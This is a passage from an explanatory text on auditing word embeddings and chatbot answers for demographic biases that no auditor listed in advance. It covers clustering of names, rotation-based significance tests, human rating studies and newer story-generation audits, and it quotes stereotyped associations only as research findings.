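6. Compare each group's three words with what chance would produce, and keep only the significant results.

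The clustering method, k-means, starts with 12 provisional centres, assigns each name to the nearest one, and moves each centre to the average of its names. It repeats these last two steps until the groups stop changing. It always returns as many groups as the auditor requests, even if the data don't naturally form that many.

To score a topic, the algorithm extends the two-group association test to any number of groups:

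score = Σ (xᵢ − x̄) · (aᵢ − ā)

Here xᵢ is the average vector of the names in group i, x̄ is the average of all the xᵢ, aᵢ is the average of the words chosen for group i, and ā is the average of the whole topic. Suppose there are two groups in two dimensions, with these invented values:

- name averages (1, 0) and (0, 1), so x̄ = (0.5, 0.5)
- word averages (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8)
- topic average (0.7, 0.7)

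The first group contributes (0.5, −0.5) · (0.1, −0.1) = 0.1 and the second contributes (−0.5, 0.5) · (−0.1, 0.1) = 0.1, so the total score is 0.2. The two-group association test would give (1, −1) · (0.2, −0.2) = 0.4 before dividing by the standard deviation. With two groups, the new score is always half of this undivided score.

A high total can mean that each group is close to its own words or far from the other groups' words, so the auditor has to look at each term in the total. Because the method measures each word against its topic's average, it can also miss a bias that the whole topic shares. If every crime word had the vector (0.8, 0.6), all of them would be closer to the first group's names. But the topic average would also be (0.8, 0.6), so the score would be zero.

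### Random rotations as a test of chance

The algorithm keeps the three strongest of several hundred words on a topic, so some high scores would appear in any data. A fair test has to make the same selection from data in which names and words have no real connection. Swinger and colleagues create such data by randomly rotating all the name vectors together, but not the word vectors. This preserves the distances among names and among words, and changes only how the two sets line up. After each rotation, the algorithm picks new words for every group. The p-value is the share of 10,000 rotations that score at least as high as the real data, with a small correction that keeps it above zero.

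In the two-dimensional example, rotating the names by an angle θ while leaving the words unchanged makes the score 0.2 cos θ, which is zero at a right angle. The embeddings in the study have 300 dimensions, and two random directions in 300 dimensions are nearly always close to a right angle, with a typical cosine of about 1/√300, or 0.06. Even a moderate alignment between names and words is therefore unlikely to occur by chance.

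With 12 groups and 64 topics, there are up to 768 results to check, and at the usual 5% level chance alone would produce about 38 false findings. The Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.000065. Ten thousand rotations cannot give a p-value below about 0.0001, so nothing would pass. Swinger and colleagues instead use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among the accepted results to 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most

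0.05 × k / 768

It then accepts the first k results. For it to accept 235 results, for example, the 235th p-value must be 0.015 or lower, and about 12 of the accepted results could be false. The guarantee holds for independent tests and some kinds of dependence. These tests all share the same name groups, so the 5% is best read as approximate.

The rotation test takes the name groups as given. It rotates all the names together, so it can show whether the groups line up with particular words, but not whether there are really 12 groups. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025), a paper on a model that embeds images and text, instead rotates every vector independently, which also breaks up clusters.

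### What the search found

Swinger and colleagues applied the algorithm to three public embeddings. In each, the groups mixed gender, race and age, although the algorithm had no information about any of these. The table shows seven of the 12 groups from the word2vec embedding trained on Google News. The researchers calculated the demographic figures afterwards.

| Typical names | Female | Mean birth year | Largest racial shares | Some associated words |
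|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janice, Jeanette | 98% | 1968 | 84% White | registered nurse, homemaker, chairwoman |
| Marquisha, Latisha | 89% | 1978 | 48% Black, 47% White | pastor, baptized, mourners |
| Kamal, Nailah | 65% | 1991 | 56% White, 32% Asian | shopkeeper, villager, cricketer |
| Miguel, Deisy | 56% | 1986 | 70% Hispanic | translator, interpreter, smuggler |
| Yael, Moses | 40% | 1989 | 79% White | kosher, hummus, bagel |
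| Dashaun, Jamell | 5% | 1984 | 59% White, 32% Black | cab driver, jailer, schoolboy |
| Keith, Gabe | 4% | 1976 | 86% White | pitchman, retired, pundit |

The group around Yael is the best evidence that the method can find a group an auditor would not have listed. It contains only about 125 of some 6,300 names, and official racial statistics would not separate it from the White category. Kalai was surprised by the group and found several members of his own family in it.

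Many associations were much more damaging than the ones about food. Among crime terms, the group of names that included Dashaun was associated with "aggravated robbery", "aggravated assault" and "felonious assault", while a group of mostly European names, such as Marko and Lucien, was associated with "tax evasion" and "falsification". Other output included slurs.

The number of significant results varied widely between embeddings. The last two columns come from a study with human raters.

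| Embedding | Training text | Significant associations | Raters chose the same group | Rated offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | Google News | 235 | 72% | 35% |
| fastText | Web | 160 | 80% | 38% |
| GloVe | Web | 442 | 48% | 24% |

The number of associations is a poor measure of how biased an embedding is. GloVe had almost three times as many as fastText, but raters recognised a smaller share of those they saw and found a smaller share offensive. An auditor who chose the embedding with the fewest associations would have picked fastText, which had the highest share of offensive ones.

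### The test with human raters

Swinger and colleagues recruited US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and asked them about society's stereotypes, not their own beliefs. Workers matched up to 12 sets of three words with the same number of name groups. The researchers chose matching over asking whether a given pairing was a stereotype, because people can find a reason for almost any pairing once they have seen it. For "registered nurse, homemaker, chairwoman", workers chose from eight groups, half of them mostly female, and most often picked the group around Janice, which the embedding also paired with those words.

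At least 18 workers judged each of the 12 highest-scoring topics in each embedding, and they earned a bonus for agreeing with the others. Because many people in a pilot did not know the names, workers first had to sort 36 names into the 12 groups, and only those who got more than half right could continue. Workers passed this test 37% of the time. In the main task, the most common choice matched the algorithm's in 65% of cases across the three embeddings, compared with roughly 12% expected from guessing among about eight options. Another 13 to 15 workers then rated how offensive the matching associations were.

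This is good evidence that the strongest associations resemble American stereotypes, but nobody rated the other 52 topics. Agreement is also an awkward measure of success for a method meant to find biases that an auditor does not already know. When American workers fail to recognise an association, it may be noise or a real prejudice from a society they know little about. People from the group concerned would be better judges, but an auditor can recruit them only after identifying the group.

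Some associations that workers recognised reflect facts rather than prejudices. The group of names around Kamal was associated with "rupees" and "dirhams", which are currencies in countries where many of those names are common. A human reader still has to separate such facts from the association between Dashaun and robbery.

### Other reasons for names and words to align

A significant rotation test shows that names and words are aligned, but word frequency can cause this alignment as well as prejudice. Suppose the first coordinate of a vector represents meaning and the second represents how common the word is. Two name groups have averages (0.6, 0.4) and (0.6, −0.4), and the words chosen for them have averages (0.5, 0.3) and (0.5, −0.3). The topic average is (0.5, 0). The score is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.24, higher than in the earlier example, although the groups differ only in how common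 their names are. A random rotation would usually destroy this alignment too, so the test could report it as a bias.

Word frequency has this kind of effect in real embeddings. Valentini and Fernandez Slezak (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, found that frequent words tended to score as male in both GloVe and skip-gram, the version of word2vec they tested. Rare words tended to score as female in GloVe. The pattern remained after they shuffled the training text, which removes any real association between words. Names also differ in frequency across groups. Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, found that White men's names occur most often in training text.

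The format of the training documents can also place words close together in an embedding. In *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry*, Quigley (2026) looked for dense clusters among 20,000 frequent words from the same Google News embedding and found seven, including first names, surnames, the cities that open news reports, and baseball players. Colours, animals and emotions formed no such clusters. Quigley suggests that the dense clusters come from recurring formats such as box scores, the tables of statistics printed after a game. That could help explain some of the enumerated associations. For example, the group around Marquisha was associated with "leading rebounder", "played sparingly" and "incoming freshman", which sound like phrases from college basketball reports.

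Quigley also shows how much a result can depend on the choice of random baseline. In GloVe, every measure of the embedding's shape differed clearly from plain random noise, but several, including the number of neighbours of the best-connected word, did not stand out from random data with the same covariance. A stricter baseline is an embedding retrained on shuffled text. Skip-gram trained this way reproduced 91% of the extra overlap between the neighbourhoods of nearby words, an apparent sign of structure. An auditor could apply the same check to bias enumeration and discount any kind of association that also appears after shuffling. This requires the training text and the means to retrain on it, so it is practical for small embeddings but not for most commercial models.

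### The "debiased" embedding

Swinger and colleagues also tested an altered version of the Google News embedding from *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016). Bolukbasi and colleagues identified a direction that separates words such as "he" and "she", then removed it from every word that is not gendered by definition. "Receptionist" should then be no closer to "she" than to "he", while "queen" remains female.

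The treatment reduced the gender associations but did not remove gender from the names. The name groups still ranged from 99% to 5% female, but the two most male groups no longer had any significant associations. The racial associations remained, as expected from a method that targets gender. A group around Shaneka and Dondre was associated with the same three words for robbery and assault as the group around Dashaun had been in the original.

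Removing the gender direction also seems to have hidden an intersectional distinction. In the original embedding, the names with the highest Black shares formed two groups, one 89% female and the other 5% female. In the altered version, the group around Shaneka and Dondre was 49% Black and 49% female. An auditor who searched only the altered embedding would have found no separate group for Black women.

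Finding no significant associations is therefore weak evidence that an embedding is safe, although Swinger and colleagues suggest it could serve as a "green light". In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) clustered the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words from the original embedding into two groups, leaving out words gendered by definition. The groups matched the words' original gender lean in 99.9% of cases before debiasing and 92.5% afterwards. "Nurse" may no longer be close to "she", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A search that compares only names with words does not examine these links between words.

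### Bias that remains without names

Links between ordinary words can also affect hiring when an employer removes names from applications. Kalai gives the example of a program that matches résumés to jobs by the similarity of their words. In the Google News embedding, "hostess" is closer to "volleyball" than to "cornerback", a position in American football, while "cab driver" is closer to "cornerback". An applicant's school sport could therefore affect which jobs the program recommends. The table shows the effect with invented vectors and their dot products.

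| | hostess (0.8, 0.6) | cab driver (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| volleyball (0.9, 0.4) | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| cornerback (0.4, 0.9) | 0.86 | 0.96 |

Swinger and colleagues call such a pattern a potential indirect bias if

(hostess − cab driver) · (volleyball − cornerback) > 0

In the example, this is (0.2, −0.2) · (0.5, −0.5) = 0.2. They applied the formula to the sets of three words that the algorithm found, comparing two name groups on two topics at a time. The result was positive for 99% of 2,713 combinations in the Google News embedding, 98% of 1,125 in fastText and 97% of 1,796 in GloVe. Race and gender could therefore still affect a decision after names are removed.

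These percentages measure how common the pattern is, not how strong, because any result above zero counts. The words are also the ones that lean most towards each name group, so the differences on both topics already tend to point the same way. Not every positive result is a proxy for race or gender. Swinger and colleagues mention that "volunteer" is closer to "volunteers" than to "recruits" because of what the words mean.

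In *What's in a Name?*, Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier to predict people's occupations from online biographies and measured how much more often it was right for one gender than for the other. Averaged over occupations in a way that gives large gaps more weight, the difference was 17.3 percentage points. Deleting first names and pronouns reduced it to 11.1 points. The corresponding gap between white and non-white people, whose race the researchers inferred from their names, fell only from 5.1 to 4.9 points. The classifier's input was a record of which words each biography contained rather than embeddings, so the remaining gaps must have come from the rest of the biographies and the occupations themselves.

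### Where the categories come back

The algorithm has no list of races or genders, but the auditor's other choices bring in assumptions about them, starting with the list of names. The list comes from US birth records, which omit people born abroad, so a name common among immigrants drops out if few American parents choose it. The list also counts each name once, however many people have it. When Swinger and colleagues instead sampled names in proportion to the population, the groups were less diverse and mostly split by gender and age, and one whole group could consist of people called Michael.

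First names also fail to distinguish some groups. No Asian American group appeared even when the researchers asked for many clusters, perhaps because many Asian American parents choose names that are common among other Americans. When the researchers used surnames from the census, a largely Asian group appeared, with names such as Yu, Feng and Nakamura. Surnames also divided the official White category. The method associated the group that included Romano with "mobsters" and the group that included Murphy with "whiskey". An auditor who used only first names would probably have missed both associations.

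The number of clusters determines which people the algorithm treats as one group. With 12 clusters, the surnames Lal, Haddad and Mensah ended up together, although they are typical of India, the Arab world and Ghana. The words for this group included "rupees" and "fatwa", neither of which fits all three. A group this broad cannot show differences between castes, although caste was the researchers' example of a bias that an auditor might overlook. *ℓBISG* (2026), a study of predicting race from names, found that Indian surnames in Florida lie apart from East and Southeast Asian ones, while Chinese, Vietnamese and Korean surnames overlap. It therefore recommends using more clusters than there are racial categories. However, adding clusters leaves fewer names in each, and there is no formula for when to stop splitting.

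A researcher then has to interpret the groups, usually by labelling them. The names in the group around Dashaun average 59% White and 32% Black by the study's own figures, so "Black men" would be a poor label. The group around Kamal is 56% White in the same statistics, perhaps partly because American records have long counted Middle Eastern people as White. *"One-Size-Fits-All"?* (2023), a study of what people expect of systems that write text, shows one way to label groups. The researchers read about ten names from each cluster, looked them up on Wikipedia, and added gender from US birth records. The clusters of East and Southeast Asian names contained both men's and women's names, while the others leaned more towards one gender, so the same clustering can separate men from women in one ethnic group and combine them in another.

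The method cannot find groups without distinctive names, however many clusters the auditor requests. An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, point out that first names probably reveal little about disability or sexual orientation. Even for race, the method covers only part of a group. A Black man called John contributes to the same vector as every other John, so the search misses any bias that would appear if the embedding reflected more information about him.

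Finding a group that combines race and gender does not show that the two interact. Measuring an interaction would require matching groups of Black men, White women and White men, but the closest groups in the Google News embedding also differ in age and racial mix.

Unsupervised enumeration thus mostly delays the use of categories rather than avoiding it. The delay is still useful, because the auditor sees the groups before deciding what to call them. Benthall and Haynes's proposal to infer groups from segregated neighbourhoods has the same strength and weakness.

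### Using the groups without labelling them

Romanov and colleagues tried to make the occupation classifier fairer by using people's names instead of any group labels. They averaged the vectors for each person's first name and surname, then clustered these averages into 12 groups. One group was mostly Asian, unlike any that Swinger and colleagues found using first names alone.

During training, one version of the method penalises differences between the clusters. Suppose the classifier gives real surgeons in one cluster an average probability of 0.8 of being surgeons, and those in another cluster 0.6. The penalty for that pair is (0.8 − 0.6)², or 0.04. A second version penalises any covariance between the name vectors and the probability of the right answer. It needs no clusters, so it doesn't depend on how many groups the auditor requests. Neither version needs people's names after training.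 The table shows the second version at the stronger of two settings, with gaps in percentage points.

| Data | Gender gap | Racial gap | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income records | 29.9 → 16.3 | 12.0 → 8.0 | 79.5% → 79.0% |
| Biographies | 17.3 → 16.9 | 5.1 → 4.8 | 78.8% → 77.9% |
| Biographies without first names and pronouns | 11.1 → 10.8 | 4.9 → 4.6 | 78.5% → 77.5% |

The large improvement on the income records is weak evidence of how well the method would work in real use. Those records contained no names, so the researchers invented a first name for each person based on the recorded race and gender. The name vectors therefore carried exactly the information needed to close the gaps. The gaps barely changed in the biographies, which had real names. Romanov and colleagues suggest other causes for this difference, including the much larger number of occupations and words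 in the biographies.

They also needed categories to evaluate the method. To measure the gaps, they had to classify everyone as male or female and as white or non-white, which they call an unrealistic simplification. The method may have helped groups that nobody had listed, but they couldn't tell without labels for those groups.

### Searches in newer models

The three embeddings date from the 2010s. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have rerun the full procedure on a current language model, so it is unknown whether current models would produce similar groups or associations.

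Some later methods find either the groups or the biases automatically, but the researcher must specify the other. *Discovering and Categorising Language Biases in Reddit* (2020) clusters biased words into topics after the researcher names two groups to compare. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) clusters the people a system has judged, without using demographic data, and looks for clusters with worse results on a measure the auditor has chosen. *Unsupervised Detection of Contextualized Embedding Bias with Application to Ideology* (2022) comes closer to finding both automatically. It uses social networks, in which similar people tend to connect, to find a biased part of the embedding space, but the result is hard to interpret and the study concerns political ideology.

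In *SODAPOP*, An, Li and colleagues (2022) chose the groups in advance but not the words to test for bias. They gave BERT, a Google model from 2018, multiple-choice questions about people in everyday situations and changed only the names. Another model generated thousands of wrong answers, and the study recorded which words in them led BERT to choose a wrong answer more often with some names than with others. BERT chose wrong answers containing "violent" about 4% more often with Black women's names than with white women's, while "funny" had the opposite effect.

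They then clustered the names by the words that misled BERT. The clusters separated white women's names from Black women's with 90% accuracy, and white women's from white men's with 98%. They separated Black women's names from Black men's with only 58% accuracy, hardly better than chance. A search that relied on clusters in this model's behaviour could easily have missed the difference between Black men and Black women.

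Current embedding models contain the kind of information the search would need. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026), a simple regression predicted applicants' gender from OpenAI embeddings of their application documents. Given a random woman and a random man, it would correctly tell which was which 99.6% of the time. Names and pronouns could account for much of this accuracy, so the result is weaker evidence of indirect bias. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) compared nine embedding models on biographies with and without gendered words, and found that the choice of model affects fairness. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) examined how language models represent first names in different occupational contexts. All three studies chose gender in advance,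 and Törnberg's selection of names by their embeddings also started from predefined ethnic groups.

Rerunning the procedure on a current language model would take more than swapping in new vectors, because the model gives a name a different vector in every sentence and splits many names into several tokens. An and Rudinger found that BERT's behaviour towards 686 names clustered by number of tokens as well as by race and gender, and that white and male names were more likely to have a single token. An auditor could therefore mistake a cluster of three-token names for a social group, or attribute an effect of token splitting to race. To separate the two effects, *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) uses 200 pairs of names, each with one single-token name and one split name from the same race and gender group, matched on frequency and length.

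An auditor could try the search on a current model by averaging each name's vectors over many sentences and repeating the clustering with different numbers of groups and different random starts. Only groups that keep reappearing deserve a closer look. A further safeguard, used in the Dutch audit, is to find clusters in one part of the data and test them on another. With names, the auditor could form the groups and choose their words using half the list, then check whether the other half is associated with the same words.

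## Searching chatbot answers for differences nobody listed

A chatbot can treat users differently in ways that no single word reveals. One person may get a simpler explanation than another, or a story with a different kind of hero. The search of word vectors could only find words and short phrases. Researchers now search whole answers by having a language model read many of them and describe the differences in plain English. They then use statistical tests to check which descriptions are accurate.

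Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of this kind, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*. They work at OpenAI, and one of them, Adam Kalai, also helped design the search of word vectors. They use "first-person fairness" to mean fairness to the person using the chatbot, rather than to someone the system is judging. People use ChatGPT more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's, so an audit of hiring decisions covers little of its use.

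### Replaying a real request under another name

ChatGPT can store a user's name and use it in later conversations. When Eloundou and colleagues studied it, it had access to a name in about 15% of chats. They used only the first message from each real conversation, because later messages depend on the chatbot's first answer. They then generated new answers to that message, changing only the stored name. The names were typical of women or men, and of Asian, Black, Hispanic or White people.

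The study covered six OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, and millions of chats. Many of the chats were private, so the study used GPT-4o for most of the reading. GPT-4o sorted about a million requests into 66 tasks, such as writing a cover letter, although two-thirds of the requests fitted none of them. It also graded GPT-4o-mini's answers to 100,000 requests for accuracy, clarity and other aspects of quality. The grades did not differ significantly by gender or race, so any bias would have to be in the content of the answers.

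### Why the score subtracts reverse stereotypes

To look for harmful stereotypes, GPT-4o read a request and two answers to it, one for a woman's name and one for a man's, without knowing which was which. It then chose one of three options: giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, the reverse would be, or neither would be. In an earlier version that revealed the groups, GPT-4o called almost any difference harmful, and often still did after the researchers swapped the groups. The score for a request is

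score = P(harmful stereotype) − P(reverse stereotype)

One real request shows why the subtraction matters. A user asked for "5 simple projects for ece", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. With the name Ashley, ChatGPT suggested education projects 48% of the time. With the name Anthony, it did so 5% of the time. If we draw one answer for each name at random, the four possible pairs have these probabilities:

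| | Anthony gets education | Anthony gets engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Ashley gets education | 2.4% | 45.6% |
| Ashley gets engineering | 2.6% | 49.4% |

If every mixed pair counts as a stereotype or its reverse, the score is 45.6 − 2.6 = 43 points, which is also the difference between 48% and 5%. If the chatbot ignored the name and gave each kind of project half the time, a quarter of the pairs would still give education to Ashley and engineering to Anthony by chance. Another quarter would show the reverse, so the score would be zero. Without the subtraction, the audit would show a 25% rate of harmful stereotypes.

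A single request is weak evidence, even if its score is large. In the longer version of *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) changed "5" to "some" in the same request, and ChatGPT then suggested engineering 95% of the time for both names. They therefore average the score over many requests. An average can hide bias if some answers follow stereotypes and others go against them, but they rarely saw answers that went against stereotypes.

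### Small averages and larger effects in stories

For random requests in English, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% in every model, or less than one extra stereotyped pair in 1,000. That average includes many requests for which a name should hardly matter, such as a maths problem. Rates were highest for open-ended writing, where the request leaves more of the answer open. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was above 2% for stories, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task.

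In the longer version, Eloundou and colleagues also tested models before reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards preferred answers. Across four models and several tasks, bias was roughly 3 to 12 times larger before this stage than after it. When asked "What is 44:4", the earlier version of GPT-4o-mini gave Melissa an answer about a ratio of adults to infants and Anthony an answer about chromosomes and genetic algorithms. The finished model gave both of them the answer 11.

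### A language model lists the differences

The stereotype score measures only one kind of difference. To find others, Eloundou and colleagues had GPT-4o carry out most of a four-step search:

1. *Propose.* GPT-4o reads a handful of requests, each with an answer for both groups, and suggests differences that occur more than once. It sees the groups only as "Model A" and "Model B", and each description can have at most six words. This step repeats with new batches.
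2. *Merge.* GPT-4o removes duplicates and combines similar descriptions.
3. *Label.* GPT-4o checks every pair of answers for each remaining difference.
4. *Select.* The researchers keep the differences that are statistically significant.

The table shows the main results for 100,000 requests to GPT-4o-mini. A figure of 50% means no difference between women's and men's names, and a higher figure means the description fitted the answers for women's names more often.

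| Difference | Result |
|---|---|
| More general, layman-friendly language | 53% |
| Simpler explanations | 53% |
| More concise and straightforward | 52% |
| More specific and technical terms | 47% |
| More detail on each point in a list | 47% |
| Slightly more professional tone | 46% |

With 100,000 independent comparisons, the margin of error would be about 0.3 points, so chance probably doesn't explain the differences. But no user could notice such small differences in their own chats. Women's names also led to more stories with female main characters, which many users might welcome. As with the word vectors, a person still has to decide which differences are harmful.

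It is less certain that the descriptions are accurate. GPT-4o's judgements of features such as simple language correlated only weakly with those of human raters, and for some features it seemed to react to differences that people did not see. Anyone can recalculate a cosine and get the same number, but these measurements depend on another language model's judgements. A significant result of 53% may reflect how GPT-4o judges the answers more than how people would.

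### What weak agreement means for an audit of race

To check the stereotype ratings, the researchers asked crowd workers to judge some of the same pairs of answers, including 50 pairs for gender. For each racial comparison, half the workers came from each of the two groups being compared. The table compares the average human rating with the ratings from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B.

| Comparison | Correlation, GPT-4o | Same direction, GPT-4o | Correlation, Llama |
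|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 90% | 0.82 |
| Asian and White | 0.75 | 68% | 0.77 |
| Black and White | 0.67 | 74% | 0.66 |
| Hispanic and White | 0.34 | 42% | 0.69 |

A correlation of 0.86 means that GPT-4o's ratings account for about 74% of the variation in human ratings (0.86²). For the Hispanic comparison, they account for only 12%. A low score for bias against Hispanic users could therefore mean that the chatbot treats them equally, or that GPT-4o's ratings miss stereotypes that people would see.

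This also weakens the finding that racial stereotypes were generally rarer than gender stereotypes. Suppose every 1,000 pairs include 10 more stereotyped pairs than reverse ones, for both gender and race, and GPT-4o recognises 9 of the gender cases and 4 of the racial ones. The audit would report 0.9% for gender and 0.4% for race, although both true rates are 1%. An auditor cannot use the correlation to correct the result, because it doesn't show whether GPT-4o finds too many stereotypes or too few.

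Eloundou and colleagues write that models from other companies did not agree substantially better with people. That is true of most comparisons, but Llama's correlation for the Hispanic comparison was twice GPT-4o's. With only 50 pairs, though, a correlation of 0.34 has a 95% interval from about 0.07 to 0.56. Even so, an auditor should test several models as raters for each racial comparison and have people from the groups concerned judge a sample of answers.

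The study compared races within each gender, Black women with White women and Black men with White men. Averaging the two comparisons could hide opposite biases, like those An and colleagues found in résumé scores. The longer version also compares women and men within each race. Gender stereotypes were strongest for White names and weakest for Asian names. The effect of gender may really depend on race, or the model may have been less able to infer a user's gender from the Asian names.

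### What OpenAI reports for later models

All six models date from 2024 or earlier. OpenAI has since included a smaller version of the stereotype test in some of its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The user gives a name, as in "Hi, I'm Ashley", and then makes a request such as "Write a fairytale". In its card for GPT-5.5, from April 2026, OpenAI gives these scores, where lower is better:

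| GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0128 | 0.0100 | 0.0088 | 0.0112 |

The scores show no steady improvement, and OpenAI considers GPT-5.5 about level with GPT-5.1. These scores are not comparable with the 2024 figures. The test uses just over 600 requests on which GPT-4o-mini had shown a lot of bias, and OpenAI divides the result by ten because these requests are much harder than ordinary ones. Choosing requests this way makes the test useful for tracking known weaknesses, but it could miss stereotypes that a new model shows on other requests.

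GPT-4o still rates the answers, and the test compares only men's and women's names. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6, also from 2026, describes the same test and again gives results only for gender. Neither card includes updated racial comparisons, where the original study was least reliable, or a new open-ended search.

### Finding groups in the answers

Most requests to a language model don't mention anyone's gender or race, but the model may still have to invent a person. In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B to describe people in 63 occupations without specifying gender. A simple program then counted pronouns and titles such as "Ms." to classify each person as a woman, a man or non-binary.

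On average, the models described more women than men, even in occupations where most workers are men. But they described women and men differently. Among the engineers GPT-4o-mini described, the words that distinguished women included "empowered" and "young", while those that distinguished men included "startup" and "technical". Auditors who only counted how many women and men appeared might have concluded that the models had overcome the old stereotypes.

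Mickel and colleagues then checked whether these differences matched the ones that appear when a prompt does state the gender. They took the distinctive words from both kinds of text and measured cosine distances between them in word2vec. For each set of words from the unspecified prompts,

score = average distance to the nearest "woman" word − average distance to the nearest "man" word

where the "woman" and "man" words come from prompts that state the gender. Suppose the set has two words, at distances of 0.3 and 0.5 from their nearest "woman" words, and 0.5 and 0.7 from their nearest "man" words. The score is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the minus sign means that the set is closer to the "woman" words. Women's and men's scores differed significantly, and the pattern was stronger in GPT-4o-mini than in GPT-3.5. The models were therefore drawing on similar stereotypes whether or not the prompt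 mentioned gender.

Part of this score may come from word2vec itself, which places stereotypically female words near each other. The method also needs enough text about each group. Non-binary people appeared in fewer than 10% of descriptions, so the word comparison left them out. Pronouns don't indicate race, so an auditor who wanted to include race would have to use names or other uncertain cues.

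### Leaving the stereotypes open

In *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations*, Pan, Raj and Zhu (2026) specify the groups in advance but not the stereotypes. They had three small open models write stories, set in 87 places such as schools, about characters whose gender, race or religion the prompt signalled. In the version with two characters, each model wrote 29,580 stories. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, listed each character's main traits and split compound ones, so a phrase about chatting casually and seeming relaxed became "conversational" and "laid-back". Another program merged traits with similar meanings.

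For each type of place, the method gives trait Y a score for group A:

S(Y, A) = (stories about A with Y − stories with Y in the group where it is rarest) / all stories about A

It keeps the trait if the score is above zero and a significance test shows that the trait's frequency varies between groups. Qwen3-32B then removes traits that belong to a group by definition, such as "female" for women.

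The formula compares each group only with the lowest-scoring one, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean, as Pan and colleagues say it does, that a trait is much more common in one group than in any other. Suppose that "nervous" appears in 30, 29 and 28 of 100 stories about each of three racial groups, and in 10 of 100 about a fourth. The frequencies differ significantly, so the method reports "nervous" as an association for the first three groups, with scores of 0.20, 0.19 and 0.18. It would be better to say that the models rarely call the fourth group nervous. The published results contain such overlaps, such as in stories about law and policy, where "anxious" is among the top associations for both White and Asian characters.

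The method found hundreds of associations for most groups, including some an auditor might not have listed, such as "entrepreneur" for Black characters. But the totals are hard to interpret because the criteria don't correct for the number of traits tested, so some associations probably arose by chance. The totals also depend on the prompt. When the researchers asked for stories about conflict and disappointment, the associations for women rose from 277 to 524 and those for men from 167 to 329.

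### One fixed attribute and eighteen open ones

Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), in *StereoTales*, tested much newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each prompt stated one fact about the main character, such as religion or income, and a situation such as a job interview. The model had to fill in the rest. There were 79 possible facts and 36 situations, which native speakers translated into ten languages:

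79 × 36 × 10 languages × 23 models = 654,120 stories

Three language models then read each story and recorded the character's profile on 19 attributes. To find out which characteristics went together, the researchers calculated

lift = P(characteristic b | the prompt states a) / P(characteristic b)

If 10% of all characters work in finance but 30% of Jewish characters do, the lift is 30% / 10% = 3. The method keeps associations that are significant after correction for multiple testing and have a lift of at least 2. This lift threshold favours uncommon characteristics. If 60% of a model's characters are women, even a job held only by women has a lift of just 1 / 0.6 = 1.67, so the method ignores the association.

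The search produced 1,580 associations, and 247 people in the UK rated how harmful they were. About 15% were harmful by a strict standard. Each of the 23 models produced between 20 and 45 harmful associations. Twelve models linked Jewish characters with finance, and all of them linked non-binary characters with the arts. These models get almost perfect scores on older tests such as the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, where Claude Opus scored 99.7%. A model can avoid stereotypes in multiple-choice questions and still reproduce them across thousands of stories, none of which looks offensive on its own. Telling the models not to use stereotypes reduced the number of harmful associations, but encouraging them to write diverse characters did not.

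Results varied widely by language. Half of the 1,580 associations appeared only when Le Jeune and colleagues analysed each language separately, and about half of a model's harmful associations occurred in no more than two languages. In English, the models often portrayed Latin American immigrants as poorly educated. An audit in English alone would miss many stereotypes that speakers of other languages encounter.

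Even the same label can refer to different people. The models generally treated majority groups more favourably, but they produced more harmful associations about Christians in the seven languages whose speakers are mostly Christian than in Arabic, Chinese and Hindi. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that "Christian" in an English prompt often led the models to write about a working-class character from Latin America. If so, the stereotypes may concern class and migration more than religion. Their method compares two characteristics at a time, so it cannot separate the effects of class and migration from those of religion, or detect a stereotype that applies only to Black women.

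The choice of raters affects which associations count as harmful. About 90% of the human raters were White, and they may not have recognised prejudices from other countries. The 23 models also rated the associations, and their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the human ones. The models rated harm related to religion, immigration and income lower than people did, and harm related to gender slightly higher. Models from different companies showed a similar pattern. This pattern and GPT-4o's weaker results on race suggest that audits with a model as the only rater will tend to be most reliable on gender, which researchers have studied most.

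### What each search still fixes in advance

The table compares these methods with the search of word vectors.

| Method | Groups or attributes fixed in advance | Wording fixed in advance | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinger and colleagues | None, but the list of names and number of clusters | Vocabulary of 30,000 words and phrases | Groups and associated words |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Two genders, four races | None: users wrote the requests | Descriptions of differences |
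| Mickel and colleagues | Gender | Two prompts, 63 occupations | Each person's gender, distinctive words |
| Pan and colleagues | Two genders, four races, four religions | A few story prompts, 87 places | Characters' traits |
| Le Jeune and colleagues | 79 values of 19 attributes | One prompt, 36 situations, ten languages | Which values occur together |

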